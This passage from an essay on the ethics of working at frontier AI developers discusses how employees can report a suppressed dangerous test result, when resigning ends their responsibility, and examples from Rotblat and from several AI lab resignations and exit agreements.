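| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because Beri and Baker lacked clear information on some cases. Whistleblowing certainly harmed 13 of the 30 careers, or 43 per cent, and the upper figure of 57 per cent assumes that it also harmed the four unclear ones. The real uncertainty is larger, because with a sample of 30, chance alone could move a figure near 50 per cent by about 18 points in either direction.

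The selection of cases is a bigger problem, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. They looked only at people who got their story out, and at cases famous enough to appear on a list. Anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, so the share of all whistleblowers who are anonymous is probably far higher than 13 per cent.

It is harder to tell whether the career figures overstate or understate the harm to whistleblowers. A dramatic dismissal can make a case famous and so more likely to be included, which would overstate the harm. But the list leaves out people who lost their jobs and achieved nothing, which would understate it. Nearly three quarters of the cases were American, and none concerned a frontier AI developer. A good machine learning researcher may find another job more easily than most of these people did, although the industry is small and people in it talk to one another.

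At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, and at least a third also bore a grudge. A company that discovers a whistleblower's grudge has therefore learned very little about whether she is right. Only 20 to 33 per cent had been complicit in the wrongdoing. Davis could reply that his theory is about who has a duty to speak, not who actually speaks, but the figure suggests that people often feel bound to report wrongs they had no part in.

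Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does with awards of 10 to 30 per cent. This would do little under California's SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A 30 per cent award would be at most $300,000 per violation, which is small compared with the equity an employee might lose. They also recommend a body that gives confidential advice, which would probably help Ruth more because she needs to know whether her evidence is good enough and who has the power to act on it.

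### From notes to newspapers

Ruth should start with the dated record she already keeps of her objections and add what the test found, who told her to omit it and the reason he gave. She should also note where the company keeps the original results, so that an investigator can ask for them and she isn't tempted to copy them. Copying them would be the most damaging mistake at this stage. Secretly recording the manager could be a crime in California, which generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. She shouldn't delete relevant messages, because innocent contacts can look suspicious once the record is gone.

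She should then see an employment lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, using her own phone and email account. The lawyer can tell her whether she is a covered employee and whether the omission looks like a violation. People often wait to see a lawyer until the company has disciplined them, and by then they may already have made an unprotected disclosure. Others confide in the company's lawyers, who represent the company, not the employee.

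Once she has that advice, Ruth can usually try the company's internal channel. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, to update those who report every month, and to share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Ruth should describe the result and the instruction, and leave out her general opinion of the leadership.

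Anonymity may not protect an employee if only three people have seen the result she reports. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that she can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. A sincere report based on a rumour could leave her unprotected.

Monthly updates can also continue long after the launch, so she should decide in advance how long to wait. California doesn't require her to report to the company first, so she can go directly to the attorney general if the launch is tomorrow or she thinks someone will destroy the results.

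When she goes to a regulator, she should start with the misleading summary and then explain the danger, because the attorney general has clearer powers over a violation than over a lawful risk. An employee who writes only about the chance of extinction may be right but give an official nothing to act on. She should also make sure her report goes to the right place. Under SB 53, companies send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a covered employee is protected only if she tells the attorney general, a federal authority or one of the permitted people inside the company. It is usually better to offer the sensitive technical details than to attach them to the first message.

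Going to the press comes last because it gives an American employee the least protection. It may still be right if the board and the regulator have both failed and the danger is grave, and Davis would say that Ruth's part in the report requires it. But she should assume that the company will identify her. Even if a reporter promises not to name her, the company can check its access logs, and people often give themselves away by including a detail that only they knew. She should not give the reporter any of the steps for making the virus, since publishing them would create the danger she is trying to prevent.

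## Resigning, and what a former employee still owes

Ruth reports the hidden test result to the attorney general. The company launches the model anyway, and she resigns. She no longer adds to the danger, but the company keeps everything she built for it, so it isn't obvious that resigning ends her responsibility.

### What leaving ends

Criminal courts have had to decide when someone who helps with a crime can escape liability by withdrawing. In the English case *R v Becerra* (1975), a burglar gave his accomplice a knife to use if anyone interrupted them. When a tenant came downstairs, the burglar said "let's go" and jumped out of a window, and the accomplice stabbed the tenant to death. The Court of Appeal held that running away was not enough. The burglar had supplied the knife, so he needed to do much more to stop his accomplice from using it.

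The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, has a similar rule. Accomplices who withdraw before the crime is committed avoid liability only if they make their earlier help useless, warn the police in time, or make some other proper effort to prevent the crime.

Ruth's company may not be committing a crime, but her position is similar because she can't take her training methods back. Suppose one of them saves the company $100 million in her last year, and the annual savings halve every year as researchers find better methods. It will save $50 million in the year after she leaves, $25 million in the next, and eventually about $100 million in total after her departure, as much as it saved while she worked there.

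She may not deserve blame for all of that, especially if she had good reason at the time to think the work was safe. But she can still be responsible for it without being to blame. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect him to feel worse than a bystander would, and to want to do something for the family. Colin, the receptionist, leaves behind almost nothing that could hurt anyone, so once he resigns he owes little more than any other citizen.

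### Joseph Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He feared that Hitler would get the bomb first and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its programme. He no longer had a reason to stay, so he left at the end of December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience.

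When he left, security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. His departure therefore gave nobody else a reason to reconsider, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August.

His later work makes him a better example. He moved into medical physics and helped run a travelling exhibition that taught the British public about atomic energy. In the 1950s he worked out that an American hydrogen bomb test had produced much more radioactive fallout than officials had let people believe. He signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, and two years later he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control. He shared the 1995 Nobel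 Peace Prize with Pugwash.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. They planned to join the debate about its use afterwards. He admitted he wasn't sure he would refuse to start such work if a similar situation arose.

Rotblat's decision was easier than Ruth's in one respect, because his reason for staying depended on a fact about Germany that someone could discover. An engineer who stays because a rival company is reckless may never learn so clearly whether that reason still holds.

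### Leaving quietly, publicly or for a rival

Resigning quietly protects an employee's privacy and friendships, and perhaps her visa. But managers can attribute it to burnout or a better offer, and colleagues who share her doubts learn nothing from it. A quiet resignation is reasonable for someone who has a sick child or little to report. It is harder to defend for Ruth, who knows about a danger that the public does not, although any disclosure she makes must still be lawful.

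A public resignation needn't be hostile. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Obsolete's *End of an Era* notes that he wanted more freedom to publish and that OpenAI offered to support his new work. He later founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies.

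Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 was angrier. He said his team had been struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's supply, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The same week, OpenAI announced that it was closing the team and spreading its work across the company. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

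Leike then joined Anthropic. A researcher who makes a move like this contributes to the new company instead of the old one, so the move makes sense only if the new company is safer or the new job does more good. It can also put more pressure on the old employer than retirement would, because a competitor gains the researcher. But if the researcher works on capabilities, her knowledge may help the new company catch up, which could make the race more dangerous.

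People also move in opposite directions. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto points out that Andrej Karpathy left OpenAI for Anthropic, while Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, left Anthropic for OpenAI. They may have had different reasons, but if two people swap companies and each claims to be joining the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon had already tried moving to a more cautious company. He started at OpenAI in 2023 and joined Anthropic in May 2026. When he resigned four months later, he was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies.

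Coxon told New York Magazine what had changed his mind. The magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 5 October, and Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026) summarises them in Chinese. Coxon had assumed society would be taking AI seriously by the time superintelligence was close. Then he discussed the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. By his account, some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. He was also frightened of the models the company was about to train, because he thought AI might soon have research ideas as good as his own.

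On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes him calling this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal messaging system). PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that neither company immediately responded.

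Coxon accused the companies of recklessness, not of breaking a rule. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and Zarkesh later argued much the same in his letter.

Many colleagues recognised their own views in Coxon's account. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes an internal message in which one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate", and Nolan quotes Marks as saying that more senior employees were more concerned. At OpenAI, the safety researcher Julie Steele said companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried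 AI would kill everyone.

This strongly supports Coxon's claim about what insiders believe, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right about the danger. Hubinger also clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself.

Over the next few days, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Ro Khanna said Congress should create an agency to regulate AI. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments, also went public.

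Coxon probably contributed to some of this, but it is hard to say how much. A 3,800-word essay that appeared four days after his post was probably already being written, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many of the same people in July. Coxon accepted that his resignation would not slow the race on its own, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

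### Why views are not effects

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the reach of Coxon's post with that of earlier resignations, including Mrinank Sharma's. Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team and worked on preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism.

| Who | Left | Main complaint | What came next | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety research lacked priority and computing power | Joined Anthropic | 6.1 million |
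| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Staff faced pressure to set aside what mattered most | Planned to study poetry | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies were gambling with people's lives | Left the AI industry | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's post reached far more people, but that does not make it more credible. Lichtenberg attributes much of its reach to timing. By September 2026, a large majority of Americans opposed having a data centre near them, and people who already disliked the industry were ready to share a warning about it. A post's popularity also helps it spread further. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, which can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones.

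The figures are also rough. Lichtenberg at one point treats the views as more than 100 million accounts, but X can count the same person more than once.

The number of people who see a resignation post is an even worse guide to what the resignation achieves. Leike's post had about a sixteenth of the views that Coxon's did, yet OpenAI created its safety committee the same month. His resignation may not have been the reason, since the company had also recently begun training a new model, but the committee was at least a change at the company he had criticised. If Ruth wants California's attorney general to look at one misleading risk report, a clear letter that only one person reads could do more than a viral post.

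Sharma's letter was also much less specific than Leike's or Coxon's. He warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and bioweapons. He planned to return to Britain and become "invisible" for a while, according to Tech Digest's *AI researchers quit, warning that ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. His letter gave the company little to answer or fix, but he may not have intended it to, since someone can leave a job to live by his values without campaigning.

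### A resignation over advertising

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week as Sharma, because the company was bringing advertising into ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she wrote that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, creating an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She feared that advertising built on this archive could manipulate people in ways nobody knows how to understand or prevent. She also thought the need for revenue would tempt OpenAI to override its own rules.

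OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News for its report *AI safety shake-up*. When it announced the adverts, the company had said that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig questioned whether OpenAI would keep those promises once it depended on the money, so the promises alone could not answer her. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which in her view had eroded its early commitments to users as it pursued engagement.

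An employee can agree with Hitzig without having any view about extinction. The people at risk are identifiable, and many of them confided in ChatGPT without knowing it would later carry adverts. The harm would also be easier to undo, since OpenAI could drop the adverts. An employee with this complaint therefore has more reason to object before resigning. They also have less reason to think that every job at the company is tainted, because someone who designs ad targeting contributes directly to the harm, while a researcher who tests models for bioweapons risk hardly contributes to it.

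### What changed people's minds

Huxiu argues that many of New York Magazine's interviewees knew about the dangers when they joined and later lost trust in their leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, said its leaders were good at listening to everyone and agreeing, and then did nothing. He described the companies' reasoning as a kind of moral debt. They would take risks now to gain power and credibility, then use both to do good later. As long as competitors kept going, the companies could keep putting off the good they meant to do.

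Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and then moved to Anthropic. He said OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and so had a reason to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks but needed to believe that its competitors were irresponsible. In his account, both arguments led to building more powerful models. His comparison deserves some weight because he worked at both companies, although he has left both and may have become more critical of them since.

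Coxon described another way that concern can fail to change anything. People at Anthropic debated the dangers at length, but he said that if everyone was polite enough, an employee could tell colleagues that they were about to doom the world and then calmly end the video call.

The interviewees did not all leave in protest. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, mostly wanted to make the transition to an AI economy less painful for workers. Some of the eight objected to military work, as Turner did at Google DeepMind, or thought they could study job losses better from outside.

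Eight people who left and agreed to talk can't show how common their experience is. Someone who raised the same concerns and got what she wanted would probably still be at the company, and so not in the article. But after reading Kokotajlo's account, a current employee can check whether leaders who agree with her ever do anything differently afterwards.

### Objections to resigning

People often worry that resignations strip companies of their most careful staff. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had employed about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and only about 16 remained. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 by the following autumn. By his count, these specialists fell from about 4 per cent of the staff to about 1 per cent. This is one former employee's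 estimate, and it leaves out people in other safety roles. That summer, OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

The objection is strongest for someone whose job lets her stop a dangerous launch, particularly if her replacement would care less. It is weak for a safety researcher whose warnings the company always ignores, and weaker still for somebody like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. His departure may have removed a worried employee from Anthropic's internal debates, but it did not take anyone off the safety team. Mishkin, who announced the staff coalition, encouraged employees who were thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

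Critics also complain that resignations offer no remedy. Forlini (2026) objects in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon named no project to stop, law to pass or leader to remove, and provided no documents. She thinks such a vague warning is more likely to produce anxiety than change. This is a fair criticism of Coxon's post as a guide for regulators, who need something specific to act on.

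But Coxon did ask fellow researchers to demand different conditions before they launched dangerous training runs, and more detail might have revealed confidential information. A witness can also be right about a danger without knowing how to fix it. Forlini accepts that Coxon's lack of detail may have made it easier for others to speak without feeling they had to prove a case first. Other former employees have been more specific. Robinson called for several layers of protection, and Hitzig suggested ways to pay for ChatGPT or govern its use of data that would reduce the pressure she feared.

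Coxon worked at Anthropic for four months, which weakens his testimony on some points more than on others. He had three years to learn how frontier researchers talk about risk, and colleagues still in their jobs confirmed that part of his account. His claim about the company's plans depends heavily on a private conversation, so it deserves more caution. He also had little time to see whether Anthropic keeps its promises when that becomes difficult. An employee of five years who disagreed with him would be a better witness on that question, unless her shares gave her a reason to defend the company.

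### The price of leaving

Developers pay much of their employees' compensation in shares that vest over time, so employees must stay for a set period before they own them. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Forfeiting the Anthropic shares makes him more credible, since few people would give up so much for a warning they did not believe.

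An employee may be tempted to delay resigning until her shares vest. Suppose an engineer has $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, but she receives none of them until she has stayed six months. If she leaves after four months, she gets nothing, whereas staying two more would get her $500,000. If she donated it, that could save 100 lives at $5,000 per life.

If the 16,000 expected deaths in the earlier example come from four years of work, two months of work accounts for about 667 of them, so waiting does more harm than good. If an almost equally good replacement is ready to start, her two months add only about 33 expected deaths and waiting looks better, provided she really gives the money away. She could reason the same way when the next shares vest, so she should set a leaving date and tell somebody.

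Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the restriction lasted for life, that people who refused to sign risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned), and that those who signed could not mention the agreement. Outsiders could therefore learn very little from most former employees' lack of public criticism.

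Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that April. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which was most of his family's wealth. He kept them in the end, as Huxiu notes, but did not know he would when he refused.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but an employee would have reason to worry about that too. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. OpenAI changed the policy only after the press exposed it, so the reversal is better evidence that publicity works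 than that the company's leaders correct their own mistakes.

The main developers publish little about the exit terms they use now, and what is known comes mostly from disputes:

- OpenAI said in 2024 that it had removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.
- Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained such clauses. It said it had stopped using them routinely, and that people who had signed were free to say so and to raise safety concerns.
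- Meta has enforced one. In 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her critical memoir. Meta said the book mixed old claims with false accusations.
- Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff in Britain not to work for a competitor for up to a year.
- xAI's terms are largely unknown.

Ruth should ask for her exit papers before she resigns and have a lawyer read them. She needs to know whether she must sign to keep her vested shares, whether she can tell people what she has signed, and when she can sell the shares. At a private company, former staff may need the company's permission to sell, which could discourage them from criticizing it for years. California generally gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, so she should not sign anything in her last meeting.

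### What she still owes

Coxon told New York Magazine that his first step was to stop taking part, his second was to resign and his third was to tell people, but that he had no idea what the fourth was. Rotblat spent half a century on his fourth step, but few former employees have his gifts, and it would be unreasonable to require the same of everyone who once worked on a dangerous project. Under a fairer standard, those who owe the most would be people who contributed a lot, learned something important and can still do something about it.

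Ruth meets all of those conditions. She owes investigators truthful answers about the hidden test, and she should correct anything she said in public that made the company look safer than it was. If she persuaded friends to join, she should tell them why she left. When she talks about what the company built, she should also say that she led pretraining, because her audience needs to know about her own part in it.

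If Ruth speaks publicly, she should say which companies she still owns shares in and separate what she saw from what she heard. She should also give dates, since her knowledge of the company's tests could be out of date within months. If the company fixes the problem she complained about, she should say so as prominently as she made the complaint. She also has to keep the details of the virus test secret, however angry she is about the launch.

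It is harder to say what Ruth should do with the money she earned. If she concludes that the work was wrong, living comfortably on her pay is awkward, though giving it all away would not undo the work. She could reasonably keep enough to support herself while she looks for another job, and spend some of the rest on reducing the danger she helped to create. She might fund independent tests of the kind her manager suppressed, or pay for a lawyer for the next tester who finds a problem.
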